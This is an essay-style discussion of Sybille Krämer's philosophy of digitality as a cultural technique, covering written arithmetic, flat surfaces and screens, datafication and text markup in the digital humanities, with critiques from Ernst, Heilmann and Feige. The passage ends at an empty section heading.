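# Sybille Krämer on digitality as a cultural technique and the data society

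## Writing and calculation as early forms of the digital

Sybille Krämer is a German philosopher of language and media who taught at Freie Universität Berlin from 1989 to 2018 and has been a guest professor at Leuphana University Lüneburg since 2019. She argues that the digital is older than the computer and grew out of writing and doing sums on paper.

In everyday speech "digital" means more or less "done with computers", but Krämer wants to separate the two. In *Cultural history of digitisation* (2020), Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) summarised a lecture in which she argued that people can better understand why digitization entered daily life so quickly and deeply once they stop equating it with computer technology. Her main recent statement, *Der Stachel des Digitalen* ("The Barb of the Digital"; Krämer, 2025), has a narrower focus. It addresses scholars who distrust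 the digital humanities, meaning research that applies computational, often statistical, methods to collections of texts, images or other sources. Its twelve theses with commentary are meant to prompt thought, not to survey the literature. Its claims about the digital are primarily about scholarship, and applying them to society at large extends them beyond their original scope.

Her argument rests on the concept of a cultural technique (*Kulturtechnik*), a learned, shared practice with signs and tools, such as reading or written calculation, that shapes what a culture can know and do. Nunn (2025), in *Der Stachel des Digitalen*, a review named after the book, lists the five dimensions along which Krämer analyses cultural techniques. The list below applies them to written arithmetic. The explanations are an interpretation, not her wording.

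- Operativity: people do things with the signs, step by step, as well as looking at them.
- Mediality: the doing depends on a material carrier, here ink, paper and the layout of columns.
- Knowledge (*Episteme*): a sum can give a result that nobody had before, and the practice affects what counts as an object of knowledge in the first place.
- Participation: a child can learn it from a teacher without being a mathematician, and others can check the work.
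- Recursivity: the practice applies to its own products, as when the result of one sum goes into the next.

Krämer also applies the concept to the present. Writing e-mails, using search engines and working on shared files make up what she calls digital literacy, and she sees it as continuous with the older literacy of letters and numbers.

### A machine on paper

Operative writing is writing that people use to carry out operations as well as to record speech. Written arithmetic is an example. It lets people do calculations that most could not do in their heads, and nobody needs to pronounce a long multiplication to work it out. Krämer's essay *Kulturtechnik Digitalität* (2020), based on a keynote to Austrian librarians, traces the written form of calculation in Europe to the decimal place-value system, which Indian mathematicians developed and Europe learned through the Islamic scholar al-Khwarizmi.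 The Latin form of his name became "algorithm", which at first meant a rule for calculating with numbers.

In a place-value system the column in which a figure stands settles how much it is worth. Position on the page therefore does part of the calculating, and two small tables, one for adding single figures and one for multiplying them, are enough for a product of any length. A writer's example, not one of Krämer's, is 207 times 34:

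```
      207
   ×   34
   ------
      828
     621
   ------
     7038
```

To multiply 207 by 34, we start with the 4. The multiplication table gives 28 for 7 and 4, so we write 8 and carry 2. For 0 and 4 it gives 0, to which we add the carried 2, and we write 2. For 2 and 4 it gives 8, which completes the row 828. We do the same with the 3, starting one column further left, and get the row 621. Then we add the columns from the right, carrying where necessary.

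Suppose we now replace every figure with a letter, A for 0, B for 1 and so on up to J for 9, and rewrite the two tables to match. The problem becomes CAH times DE. Someone who doesn't know that the letters stand for numbers can look up H and E, find CI, write I, carry C and continue in the same way until HADI, which means 7038, is at the bottom. That person needs the tables, the layout and some patience. Only the people who set the problem and use the answer have to know what the marks mean.

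On Krämer's account, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz understood a rule of calculation as a rule for manipulating written marks purely schematically. Nunn reports that in the 2025 book Krämer calls the resulting state a blindness to interpretation, which for people is temporary because they return to the meaning when the sum is finished. Leibniz at first hoped for a universal calculus of thought that would decide whether any given sentence was correct and generate all the true ones. Krämer credits Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results of 1931 with showing that no machine could do this. Leibniz instead produced calculi for particular areas of mathematics and logic. She writes that he saw from the start how machine-like these operations were, and therefore confined them to formal notation rather than extending them to ordinary language.

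Krämer has held some version of this view since her 1988 book *Symbolische Maschinen* ("Symbolic Machines"). She uses the term for a procedure that only turns rows of symbols into other rows of symbols. People carried out such procedures long before anyone built a machine to do it, and she calls this ability the "computer in us".

The zero in 207 matters for Krämer's argument because it suggests that notation can give people new things to think about. A column on a counting board can be left empty, but on paper somebody has to mark it, or 207 becomes 27 and the product becomes 918. Once the mark exists, the rules treat it like any other figure, as they did above when the table gave 0 for 0 and 4, so the gap starts to behave like a number. Krämer describes zero as the quantification of emptiness, and says that with it the concept of number became separate from things one can count. More generally,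 she says that a sign system of this kind is both medium and tool, because people use it to produce the very things it represents. This needs qualifying as history, because Babylonian scribes used a placeholder for centuries without, as far as anyone knows, treating it as a number. The notation made the number zero possible but probably did not bring it about alone.

### The argument for a digital without computers

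Put as premises and a conclusion, her case is short:

1. The digital consists in breaking something continuous into discrete elements, coding these elements and recombining them.
2. Alphabetic writing and written calculation already do this.
3. So digitality does not depend on computers.

Speech is a more or less continuous stream of sound. An alphabet divides it into a few dozen units, gives each a fixed mark and lets writers recombine the marks into any word, including new ones. Fluent reading depends on ignoring this structure, but people can calculate with it. Krämer cites the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 statistically analysed the letter sequences in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. She also points out that a machine can identify a text's language with great accuracy from the probabilities of its letter sequences, without understanding the language. Scholars have long used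 discrete units of their own, such as page numbers, concordances, catalogues and subject indexes, to find and rearrange material without reading a book from beginning to end.

Krämer calls this early stage "embryonic digitality" (*embryonale Digitalität*). In the foreword she introduces it as "my conjecture" (*Vermutung*) and ties it to a literacy of letters and numbers rooted in printing. Her publisher, Suhrkamp, omits this qualification on its English page for the book, *The Barb of the Digital* (2025), and writes that academic practices "possessed an embryonic digitality long before the first computers".

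The caution makes sense, because the thesis contains two claims. The conceptual claim follows from the premises, since the definition doesn't mention computers and anything that satisfies it counts as digital. The word "embryonic" adds the historical claim that the earlier forms developed into the later ones, which resemblance alone can't establish. For written calculation, Krämer traces a line of descent from al-Khwarizmi's rules through Leibniz's calculi to formal procedures that a machine can run. Her evidence for the alphabet looks thinner. Letters later proved easy for statisticians and computers to process, which shows that alphabetic writing suited them, but not that it led to them.

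Krämer thinks the computer does more than speed up what clerks did with pens. In Nunn's summary, she names computing power, networking, sensor technology and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on examples) as the four core components of present-day digitization. All four depend on datafication, the conversion of signs, things and events into data that machines can process. In the 2020 essay, she describes a move from reading texts to calculating with data, and adds that calculating with data does not abolish reading, just as writing did not abolish speech.

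Krämer still sees writing at work in digital technology. The page for her fellowship at the IFK, a research centre for cultural studies in Vienna, describes an "imperialism" of writing, in which nearly all digital applications start from someone's use of letters and run on the decision logic of a two-letter, binary alphabet. The claim about users is now dated, but the claim about the binary alphabet holds however people communicate with their devices. Till Heilmann, a media scholar then at Bonn, suggested in 2020 that digital devices might be moving human input away from eye and finger and back towards mouth and ear.

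### Is the definition too wide?

If cave-dwellers' tallies, medieval indexes and smartphones are all digital, the word may no longer be very informative. Krämer and Pias (2020) raise this problem in *Einleitung*, the introduction to a volume on the vocabulary of digitization. They warn that words become almost meaningless when applied to everything, to totalities that exclude nothing, and that concepts need boundaries. They were worried about the habit of calling the whole computerised world "digital", but the warning also applies to Krämer's own usage, because detaching the word from the computer makes it apply to more things.

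In *Anfänge. Über Diskurse der Digitalisierung*, a contribution to the same volume, Heilmann (2020) examined a selection of German reference works on media and found that all of them define the digital by its opposition to the analogue. He says this definition works in signal engineering but works badly when writers apply it to culture and society, where "analogue" tends to become a name for whatever is natural, authentic or human. In his view, the contrast becomes less useful as the idea of the digital widens.

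Heilmann does cite Krämer's early work on the link between written calculation and machines with approval, but his own concept of digitality reaches back much further than hers. He starts from the Latin *digiti*, fingers, and from the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that speech and tool use share the same basis in the brain. For Heilmann, digitality is the basic way in which humans have related to the world since the beginnings of culture. It is hard to think of a human activity that this leaves out, so any objection that Krämer's concept is too broad applies even more to his.

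Krämer insists that something always remains outside datafication. In the 2020 essay, she describes a fundamental gap between cutting texts and images into elements and understanding them as wholes, in context. A melody as someone hears it, or a painting as someone looks at it, is not digital by her definition.

The definition also helps explain why some fields adopted computational methods earlier than others. Krämer and Pias observe that a text, unlike a picture, already consists of discrete characters and is therefore especially easy to digitize, and that literary studies took up computational methods well before image analysis did. The definition is less helpful in explaining why digitization spread so fast, the question behind the 2020 lecture. Alphabets had existed for millennia, and place-value arithmetic for many centuries, before anyone built an electronic computer. Widespread familiarity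 with discrete signs may have made the change easier to absorb, but it can't explain the timing, for which we have to look to electronics, money and war.

### Does digitality need a device?

Wolfgang Ernst, in *Die grosse Transkription*, a collection of unpublished lecture notes from around 2020 to 2022, would begin the history of the digital at a different point. Ernst works at Humboldt University in Berlin in media archaeology, a branch of media theory whose scholars study how devices physically operate before considering their cultural effects. He heads one part of the notes with the claim that digitization is "no longer a mere cultural technique, but technology". He says that scholars of cultural techniques are interested in the moment when people replaced counting stones with written signs, whereas media archaeology begins when people build those signs back into objects, so that something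 other than a human being can carry out the operations.

Ernst uses Krämer's 1988 book to argue against her. She wrote there that a symbolic machine exists only on paper and is not an apparatus with a place in space and time. Ernst answers that such a machine lacks reality as long as it remains symbolic. Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine has an endless tape, while every real computer has limited storage, takes time and obeys the laws of thermodynamics.

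This is less damaging than it sounds, because the multiplication above was also a physical process. A person carried it out with pencil and paper, took time over it, and could have made a mistake. Ernst partly concedes the point when he asks whether paper has no materiality of its own. Physical noise doesn't distinguish the page from the circuit either. Ernst stresses that every written letter is physically noisy and that readers have to recognise it as a pattern, but he says much the same of bits, which exist in hardware as voltages that a circuit must tell apart well enough. In both cases, the reader or the circuit treats continuous matter as if it were discrete, as one would expect from Krämer's definition.

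Ernst's better argument concerns the analogue-to-digital converter, the component that measures a continuous electrical signal, such as one from a microphone, and turns the measurements into numbers. He says that digitization here turns signals the alphabetic code could not reach into writing for the first time, rather than copying one kind of writing into another. The definition easily covers this case, since a converter breaks something continuous into discrete, coded elements. The history does not, because Krämer's early examples all begin with marks that people have already made, while sound recording needed devices with no obvious ancestor in manuscript copying or bookkeeping.

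Her texts allow a reply to Ernst. In a 1989 essay that Heilmann quotes, she described computerization as the realisation in apparatus of an older idea, that people can use symbolic products as technical instruments. She can therefore accept nearly everything Ernst says about the apparatus and keep her thesis about the idea. Some of the dispute is then about terminology, since she uses "digitality" for a form that signs can take and he uses "digitization" for an event in a circuit. The choice still matters in practice, because the history of arithmetic does little to explain why a digital recording distorts a sound but helps a good deal in explaining why a card catalogue turned so readily into a database.

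Scale may be the harder problem for her. Krämer and Pias summarise an argument by the media scholar Florian Sprenger that people could once work through an algorithm by hand, but computers now process so much data so quickly that no human could do the same work, and at that point the difference in quantity becomes one in kind. Anyone can multiply 207 by 34 on paper, but nobody can redo what a search engine does in a second. Krämer presents this view without dissent, and it is compatible with her claim that both operations share a form. It is harder to reconcile with the image of an embryo, which suggests a single organism growing larger.

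Hiltmann (2022), in *Vom Medienwandel zum Methodenwandel*, also sees a break. He regards digitization as a fundamental change in human communication, based on the distinction between data and their representation. The paper sum has no such distinction. The 8 in the right-hand column is at once the stored figure, the visible figure and the figure used in the next step. In a computer these are separate, because the screen displays the figure while the calculation happens elsewhere. Krämer's description of signs as both medium and tool therefore fits paper very well, but is much less suited to the screen.

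## Flat surfaces, screens and the machinery behind them

Krämer's own account of the split between what a screen shows and what the machine does starts from how people treat paper.

Krämer (2023), in *The ‘Cultural Technique of Flattening’*, points out that every surface people can perceive has dents, bulges and scratches, and that whatever we write on is the outside of a solid body. Readers nevertheless treat the surface as if it had no depth and everything that matters were visible. She calls this artificial flatness (*artifizielle Flächigkeit*), and the practice of treating surfaces this way the cultural technique of flattening (*Kulturtechnik der Verflachung*). Her examples range from skin tattoos and cave paintings to maps, forms, tickets, credit cards and smartphones.

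In German, *Verflachung* usually means that something has become shallow, but Krämer uses the word without that negative judgment. In *Wider die Tiefenrhetorik* ("Against the Rhetoric of Depth"), Krämer (2020) criticises scholars in the humanities for assuming that what matters must lie hidden behind what they can see. Nunn reports that in the 2025 book she treats interpretation and work on surfaces as dependent on each other, and objects only to ranking interpretation so far above work on surfaces.

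### Why flat surfaces are useful

In *From Dissemination to Digitality*, Krämer bases part of her explanation on the human body. She argues that we orient ourselves by three perpendicular axes: left and right, above and below, and front and back. The front-back axis causes trouble because we can neither see nor control what is behind us. A marked surface removes that axis, which Krämer (2024) calls an amputation in her lecture slides *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The Non-Reason of Chatbots"). This leaves a space that people can survey, control, share and carry.

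Things can be hidden behind the reader or behind whatever the reader is looking at, and Krämer's claim that a flat surface leaves nothing hidden doesn't distinguish between the two. A sheet of paper doesn't help with the first, but it does help with the second. In a warehouse, one crate can block the view of another, whereas in an inventory each crate has its own line and no line covers any other. Her argument needs only this second sense, although it holds for a single sheet and not for a book, in which page 1 covers page 300. Page numbers and indexes partly make up for this.

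The rest of her explanation concerns time. Time has one dimension and space has three, so a two-dimensional surface sits between them, and people can use it to turn time into space or space into time. A composer writes a sequence of sounds as an arrangement of notes, and an orchestra turns the arrangement back into a sequence. The marks on a sundial let people read the hour from the position of a shadow. Unlike moments, which pass and don't come back, marks on paper stay put, so anyone can return to an earlier mark or rearrange them.

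Krämer's example of rearranging is the legend of Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, who at the age of nine had to add up the first hundred numbers in class. His classmates presumably added them one after another. Gauss took one number from each end, then the next from each end, and so on:

```
1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 98 + 99 + 100

(1 + 100) + (2 + 99) + (3 + 98) + ... + (50 + 51)

   101    +   101    +   101    + ... +    101

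50 × 101 = 5,050
```

Every pair has the same sum, because each step inwards raises the smaller number by one and lowers the larger by one. A hundred numbers make 50 pairs. In Krämer's reading, moving signs in space produces a pattern that makes the answer obvious, and much of the thinking takes place outside the head, between eye, hand, brain and paper.

The Gauss example supports the more modest claim that a good layout can make a pattern easy to notice and show to others, but the layout doesn't fully explain the solution. Gauss could rearrange the numbers only because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, and the layout doesn't show that. A clever child could also do the pairing without writing anything down.

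Her other example, from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, is better evidence that a drawing can teach somebody something. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy to double the area. The boy doubles the sides and gets sixteen. He tries sides of three feet and gets nine, which is still too much, and admits that he doesn't know. After more questions and drawings, he finds that a square built on the diagonal of the first has an area of eight. Krämer stresses that the boy can see from the drawing that he is wrong before he has any idea what the answer is.

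### The medium as messenger

Krämer calls a surface of this kind a medium and thinks of media as messengers. A messenger connects two sides that have no direct contact, such as the invisible world of numbers and a person with a pencil. In *Medium, Messenger, Transmission*, she applies this model to money, translation, angels, infectious diseases and psychoanalysis.

We stop noticing a medium when it works well. We hear a voice rather than vibrating air, and we follow a film without thinking about the screen until it flickers. Krämer compares this with the middle term of a syllogism, which connects the two premises but does not appear in the conclusion. In the syllogism "all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, therefore Socrates is mortal", the middle term is "human".

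A medium leaves a trace on what it carries. Krämer discusses the example of Gerhard Mercator's 1569 world map. No flat map can keep both the angles and the areas of a globe correct. Mercator kept the angles, so that a course on a constant compass bearing appears as a straight line. As a result, lands far from the equator look much too large. A navigator can ignore this, but someone who concludes from the map that northern countries are enormous has mistaken a trace of the medium for a fact about the world.

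Krämer contrasts the messenger with two other ideas of communication. Jürgen Habermas's ideal is a dialogue that ends in agreement, and she objects that this makes any medium between the speakers look like a nuisance. In her view, the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Friedrich Kittler went too far the other way and treated media as sovereign agents. In her account, modern thinkers transferred creative power from God to human beings, and media theorists then transferred it to media. A messenger has no such sovereignty, because it acts on behalf of others.

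Krämer may be closer to McLuhan and Kittler than her criticism of them suggests. In the essay she criticises them only in passing and quotes neither. Her own account of zero also gives notation more influence than one would expect of a messenger. She sees the problem, asks whether her model rejects too much, and answers with the idea of the trace. The remaining disagreement is mostly about explanation. On her reading, McLuhan and Kittler explain historical change by the medium alone, whereas if the medium is a messenger, one still has to ask who sent it, who received it and what they wanted.

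### What the screen covers

In her 2020 essay for librarians, Krämer describes the smartphone as the culmination of the long use of small, portable, mostly rectangular surfaces. A train schedule on a phone screen, for example, continues the printed timetable, with rows, columns and everything in view.

But behind the screen, the phone sends a request across several networks, a server retrieves the data, and a program decides which connections to list first. The traveller can't survey these protocols, programs and machines, let alone control them. The depth that readers learned to disregard on paper has returned, and what happens there now affects what they see. Krämer therefore calls the flat display a mask. The user sees the interface, and underneath it is the processing that she calls the subface, a word she borrows from Frieder Nake, a computer scientist and pioneer of computer art.

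She regards this as a reversal. Flat surfaces came with what she calls a promise of transparency (*Transparenzversprechen*). Catalogues, indexes and written rules of calculation let people find a passage or check a result for themselves. With networked computers, transparency gives way to opacity, and users lose control even over the data they leave behind.

The contrast holds only if it doesn't overstate how transparent the age of paper was. Krämer adds that the promise held only for people with access to schools and libraries. Print also had hidden machinery, since a newspaper reader in 1900 couldn't see the advertisers or the censor at work. But they had finished by the time the paper reached the reader, whereas the server is still at work while the traveller reads and can send two people different pages from the same address. This difference seems to describe what has changed better than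 a move from transparency to opacity does.

Opacity also has several causes, which the picture of a region behind the screen doesn't distinguish. Krämer says that users "usually" cannot see into this region, which allows for exceptions. Engineers can look up how the common internet protocols work, so users who don't understand them mainly lack training. A company's ranking program may be clear to its staff but secret from everyone else. With trained neural networks, even the builders have trouble explaining how a result came about. Teaching may help with the lack of training and disclosure rules with the secrecy, but neither would do much to make neural networks easier to explain. Krämer's 2023 essay also cites the sociologist Bruno Latour, who observed that people stop looking inside a machine once it runs well.

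Nunn doubts that flattening describes digital scholarship. Digital annotations add layers of information to a text, he says, and digital editions increase its complexity by showing variants and the history of its transmission. This objection would succeed if flattening meant simplifying, but in Krämer's sense a printed page with three columns of variants is as flat as a page from a novel. His criticism works better against her narrow picture of the digital humanities as statistics on large collections. An edition that lets readers switch layers on and off also fits quite well with her claim that depth has returned behind the screen.

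### Is time a third dimension?

Krämer proposes that the returning dimension is time. A paper score turns time into space on the sheet, and the performance takes place somewhere else. On a networked screen, the marks themselves can set off operations, as when someone clicks a link or scans a QR code. In her 2023 essay, Krämer adapts Nake's term and calls time itself something like the subface of the surface. She considers the objection that three-dimensional graphics are the obvious way for depth to return, and replies that they still rest on a flat display, to which computing adds movement.

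Her main technical example is Bigtable, Google's storage system for very large amounts of data. As she describes it, an ordinary table identifies a cell by row and column, and Bigtable adds a timestamp as a third coordinate. She connects this with the speed of computing. A search through billions of documents takes the machine some time but seems instantaneous to the user. The philosopher Henri Bergson distinguished clock time from duration as people live it, and she suggests that "micro-temporality", a machine time too fast to perceive, is a third form. She also says that a web search is nearly unrepeatable, because the programs that collect pages for the search engine, called crawlers, add millions of documents within seconds. Her Leipzig theses give a figure of about 1.4 million new or changed pages a second.

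The engineers' own description makes the timestamps look less mysterious. Chang, Dean and colleagues (2006), in *Bigtable*, define the system as a map from three keys to a stored value:

```
(row, column, timestamp) → contents
```

In the Bigtable paper's example, each web page has a row, one column holds the page's contents, and the cell for CNN's home page contains three versions from different times. The newest comes first so that programs can read it first. Each timestamp is a 64-bit whole number. Bigtable can assign it from the clock, in microseconds, or the program using the table can supply its own number. "Dimension" here means one more key for looking something up, like the date a filing clerk writes on each draft of a contract.

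The timestamp and the imperceptible speed therefore involve different kinds of time. A timestamp labels a version and puts it in order, whereas micro-temporality concerns how long an operation takes. Each can occur without the other, since the clerk's dated drafts are slow and a pocket calculator answers at once but keeps no versions. Chang and colleagues also report that Google used Bigtable both for long batch jobs, where nobody was waiting for an answer, and for serving data to users quickly.

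The unrepeatable search involves neither of these. The search can't be repeated because the collection changes between queries, as a library's catalogue does, only much faster. Timestamps could even help. If a search engine kept every version of every page, along with its old ranking programs, somebody could run last Tuesday's search again. In the example by Chang and colleagues, the system keeps only the three most recent versions of each page and automatically deletes the rest. Whether anyone can repeat a search therefore depends partly on what the operator decides to store.

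Micro-temporality is also hard to defend as a third form alongside Bergson's two. The machine's operations take a measurable number of microseconds, which is clock time, and the user's experience of no wait belongs to lived time. Micro-temporality isn't unique to computers either. Film projectors show frames faster than viewers can tell them apart, and Krämer herself notes that the micro-temporality of technical media is not new. Her observation about links and codes is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on Bigtable and identifies something that paper can't do.

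She has never presented the idea as settled. She raises it as a question in the Leipzig theses and as a hypothesis for closer study elsewhere in *From Dissemination to Digitality*, and in 2023 she described it as "still a hypothesis, if not speculative".

### What the cloud consists of

*From Dissemination to Digitality* responds to John Durham Peters, an American media theorist who has written about clouds both in the sky and in computing. Krämer finds the comparison useful up to a point. Clouds block the view, and people who store their data in "the cloud" can't see what happens to it. But the word also suggests something with almost no substance, while networked computing consumes material resources that are needed to build and use chips and smartphones.

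The same caution applies to her own term "subface", which suggests physical equipment no more than "cloud" does. The largest Bigtable installations, for example, already ran on thousands of servers in 2006, according to Chang and colleagues. All of those servers had to be manufactured, housed and supplied with electricity.

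## How signs become data that machines read

Krämer thinks the spread of data changes what it means to call the world readable. She starts from *Die Lesbarkeit der Welt* ("The Readability of the World"), in which the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg traced the history of this metaphor. Augustine thought that God had written the book of nature as well as the Bible, and Galileo thought it was written in the signs of geometry. In the twentieth century, scholars began to treat human actions and whole cultures as texts. In her essay for librarians, Krämer argues that this readability is turning into the machine readability (*Maschinenlesbarkeit*) of a "data universe". Signs are machine-readable when a machine can identify and process them, whether or not a person can read them. One of her examples is the genetic code, which machines analyse very well but human eyes can't take in.

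"Reading" means something different when machines do it. The readers Blumenberg describes wanted to know what the world meant, whereas a machine that reads a barcode only identifies it and looks something up. Galileo doesn't fit well among those earlier readers, because reading his book of nature required calculation. Calculation is therefore probably less new than machines producing, reading and processing signs, often with nobody looking.

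### Three claims about data

According to Nunn's summary of the 2025 book, Krämer calls datafication (*Datifizierung*) a symbolic form, the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's term for the basic ways in which people give shape to their world, such as language and myth. Krämer makes three claims about datafication.

One reason to think that something always remains outside datafication is the gap Krämer describes between cutting up a text and understanding it. A simpler reason is that every recording is selective. A second recording can add what the first left out, but it will leave out something else. This supports the claim that something always remains outside, without implying that any particular thing can never be recorded.

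She also claims that people make data rather than find them, so she rejects the common description of data as a "raw material". She objects to the word "mining" for the same reason in her entry on the digital humanities for *Digitalität von A bis Z* ("Digitality from A to Z"), a handbook that Arnold, Bernhardt and colleagues edited in 2024. Instead of *data*, Latin for "things given", she prefers *capta*, "things taken", a term from Johanna Drucker, an American scholar of visual and digital culture. In nine theses from 2018, Krämer pointed out that even a calendar date makes sense only to people who share a calendar.

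Data can be made without being invented. Somebody has to decide that the commas in a letter are worth counting, but two people who count them should get the same number. Scientists also use "raw" in a harmless sense, for an instrument's readings before anyone has corrected them. Krämer's objection applies to the idea that no choices came before the readings.

Krämer also claims that signs become data when we can treat them as points with a location. Her model is René Descartes's coordinate system, which gives each point on a page a pair of numbers so that people can turn curves into equations and back. If we describe texts by numbers, we can treat them as points too and measure how far apart two of them are.

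Feige (2025), in *Kritik der Digitalisierung* ("Critique of Digitization"), agrees with Krämer that people make data, but he draws a harsher conclusion. Following the social philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, he argues that datafication is not neutral and that it radicalises instrumental reason, meaning reasoning about how efficiently we reach a goal but not about whether the goal is worth reaching. He writes that the concept of a mobile phone does not require it to track its owner, but that it is no accident that phones do. Companies can trade a profile that combines the owner's movements with information about shopping, food and choice of partners, and other people can then treat the owner's actions as behaviour to predict and control.

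Krämer's claim that people make data supports part of Feige's argument, because it lets us ask who chose what to record and why. But it doesn't follow that the choice always serves efficiency or control. Scholars who prepare a manuscript for a computer have to ask which distinctions are worth recording, and that is a question about ends. Feige's argument is stronger for the phone, whose owner has little say in what it records. Anyone who extends Krämer's account from scholarship to society at large has to add something like Feige's questions about power.

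### Turning a text into data

Blanke and Prescott (2016), in *Dealing with Big Data*, distinguish between scanning a book, which produces a set of images, and typing in and marking up its text so that software can process its parts. They note that other writers call the second step datafication. Krämer makes the same distinction. Readers can tell a heading from running text and recognise a name without thinking, but somebody has to make this tacit knowledge explicit for a machine.

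Here is an invented chapter opening, first as a reader sees it and then with markup in the style of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard that philologists developed for coding texts:

```
Florence
Florence left Florence in May.

<head>Florence</head>
<p><persName>Florence</persName> left
<placeName>Florence</placeName> in <date>May</date>.</p>
```

The same eight letters occur three times. A reader sees at once that the sentence is about a woman who left a city. With the tags, a program can list the places in the book without including her. The heading could refer to either the woman or the city, but the encoder tagged it only as a heading, so a scholar who later counts mentions of the city may miss one. Someone interested in verbs or handwriting will find no tags for them and has to mark up the text again.

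Krämer compares this work to writing the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter as *a + b = b + a*. The formula shows a pattern that many separate sums share, and people can then apply it mechanically. She concludes that the conversion requires human judgement at almost every level.

Some kinds of datafication need much less markup. Blanke and Prescott mention the Google Ngram Viewer, which uses books split into short chunks. Krämer requires markup only where the aim goes beyond coding a sequence of letters, so her account allows for such cases. Software can also do some of the marking. Blanke and Prescott describe how a program called OpenCalais extracts names from the Wikipedia article on Indonesia but misses the adjective "Indonesian". Programs have become much better at this since 2016, but somebody still has to decide that names are worth extracting.

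Her example of a disputed choice is the edition of Ludwig Wittgenstein's papers in Bergen, Norway. The editors decided against both TEI and SGML, the general markup language on which TEI then rested. A manuscript can give editors good reason to do this, because SGML works best when elements sit wholly inside one another, and a crossed-out passage that starts halfway through one sentence and ends halfway through the next doesn't fit. But other people's software can't read a private code. The Bergen archive later converted its transcriptions to a TEI format.

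### Libraries and what falls through the net

A standard also affects which texts survive. Files in a format that nobody supports any more may be lost when operating systems change. Krämer sees a conflict between scholarship, which needs standards that last for a very long time, and digital products and research grants, which come and go quickly. Humanities scholars from different disciplines also hardly agree on what counts as research data worth keeping.

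Krämer assigns much of this work to libraries. A catalogue entry traditionally described a physical book on a shelf. Librarians now increasingly describe what a text contains, and they need metadata, or data about data, that suit films and sound recordings as well as books. She therefore thinks libraries not only provide a service but also help create the conditions people need to handle data competently.

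Linked data is the most ambitious version of this. Records in different collections use shared identifiers, so a letter in one archive and a portrait in another can both point to the same woman called Florence. Krämer cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who in 2006 imagined a library in which every word of every book would be linked to the others. That would require a person or program to decide, millions of times, which Florence each "Florence" refers to. Krämer mentions other obstacles, including copyright and the PDF, which imitates a printed page and so makes the text harder for machines to read than for people.

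Digitization lets scholars study large numbers of forgotten books. Krämer warns, however, that whatever isn't digitized drops out of cultural memory, and at one point she even says that it no longer exists. This is too strong, since an archivist can still fetch an unscanned diary from its box. But the diary won't turn up in a search or affect a count, and a scholar who relies on searches may never learn of it.

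Gaps can also arise inside a digitized text. Before analysing texts, researchers often remove "stop words", very common words such as "and" or "in" that seem to add little to the content. Krämer recalls that Roberto Busa, a Jesuit pioneer of computer text analysis, studied the word *praesentia* ("presence") in Thomas Aquinas together with the preposition "in". Standard stop-word removal would have deleted one of the two words he was studying.

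### Patterns that people can't see

Krämer calls the computer a forensic machine and compares it to a microscope and a telescope. It can find traces in a single object that are too small for human eyes, and patterns in collections too large for anyone to read. She suggests that digital tools may be more useful the more a question resembles a search for patterns nobody meant to leave. Identifying the author of an anonymous text is a good example, because writers pay little attention to how often they use small words.

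Clustering shows how such a search works. In this example, which is not Krämer's, we count how often three texts use "upon" and "whilst" per thousand words. Text A has 2 and 1, text B has 3 and 1, and text C has 8 and 7. Each text becomes a point, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances:

```
A = (2,1)    B = (3,1)    C = (8,7)

A to B:  √(1² + 0²) = 1
A to C:  √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5
B to C:  √(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8
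```

A program that groups the nearest points puts A and B together and leaves C apart, without using the meaning of either word. Anyone can see the groups when there are three points on a page, but nobody can picture them when each text has thousands of word counts. The program still calculates the distances in the same way.

Now suppose we also count the word "sea". A and C never use it, and B, a story about sailors, uses it 12 times per thousand words:

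```
A = (2,1,0)    B = (3,1,12)    C = (8,7,0)

A to B ≈ 12.0    A to C ≈ 8.5    B to C ≈ 14.3
```

A now belongs with C. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the first grouping reflects habits of style and the second mostly subject matter. This is one reason why John Burrows's Delta, a well-known method for attributing texts, relies on the most frequent words, which other researchers throw out as stop words. Nunn reports that Krämer stresses the decisions people make about which features to examine, which mathematics to use and how to display the result.

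### Augustine and 600 later books

Krämer discusses one example at length, a study by the literary scholar Andrew Piper. He began with the *Confessions*, Augustine's account of his life and his conversion to Christianity, and assumed that a changed person would need new words. The blog post *I’m very interested in Andrew Piper’s new work on the “conversional novel”* (2015) quotes his description of two measures. One compares the language of a text's first half with that of its second, and the other compares how varied the language is within each half.

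As Nunn retells it, Piper built a model of the *Confessions* that treats pieces of text as points, and found that the pieces from before and after the conversion differed significantly. He then applied the model to 450 novels and 150 autobiographies from the late eighteenth to the early twentieth century. The novels were in German, French and English, according to the announcement reproduced in Durusau's *Modelling Plot* (2015). Piper found the same two-part structure in literary texts but not in philosophical ones.

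His measures detect a change of vocabulary, and conversion is only one possible cause. The last four books of the *Confessions* turn from Augustine's life story to memory, time and the opening of Genesis, so the words would change there even if his beliefs had stayed the same. A novel that moves from a village to a battlefield halfway through could also score highly. Still, a critic can use the results to choose which of 600 books to reread with conversion in mind. Krämer wants computation and interpretation to work together in this way, with the machine bringing out a hidden pattern and a reader working out what it means. In 2020, however, she noted growing doubts about whether the results of digital methods justified the immense effort.

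Krämer's other main example fits the word "forensic" better. When Vesuvius erupted almost 2,000 years ago, it turned the papyrus scrolls of a library in Herculaneum into black lumps. Researchers have trained algorithms to detect traces of ink in them and have recovered parts of the text. Whether a spot contains ink is a fact that doesn't depend on the algorithm's report, but no such fact settles whether a novel tells of a conversion.

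This difference helps with an objection from Feige. He grants that machines can identify structures that people can't see from within their own practices, but argues that the machines rework those practices rather than merely uncover facts. That seems wrong about the ink, which was there all along, but plausible for crime forecasting, another of his examples. If police patrol more often where a program expects offences, they will record more offences there, and the next forecast will draw on those records. Krämer acknowledges a related problem when she writes that prejudices in training data become embedded in the algorithms.

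### Is this what digital humanists do?

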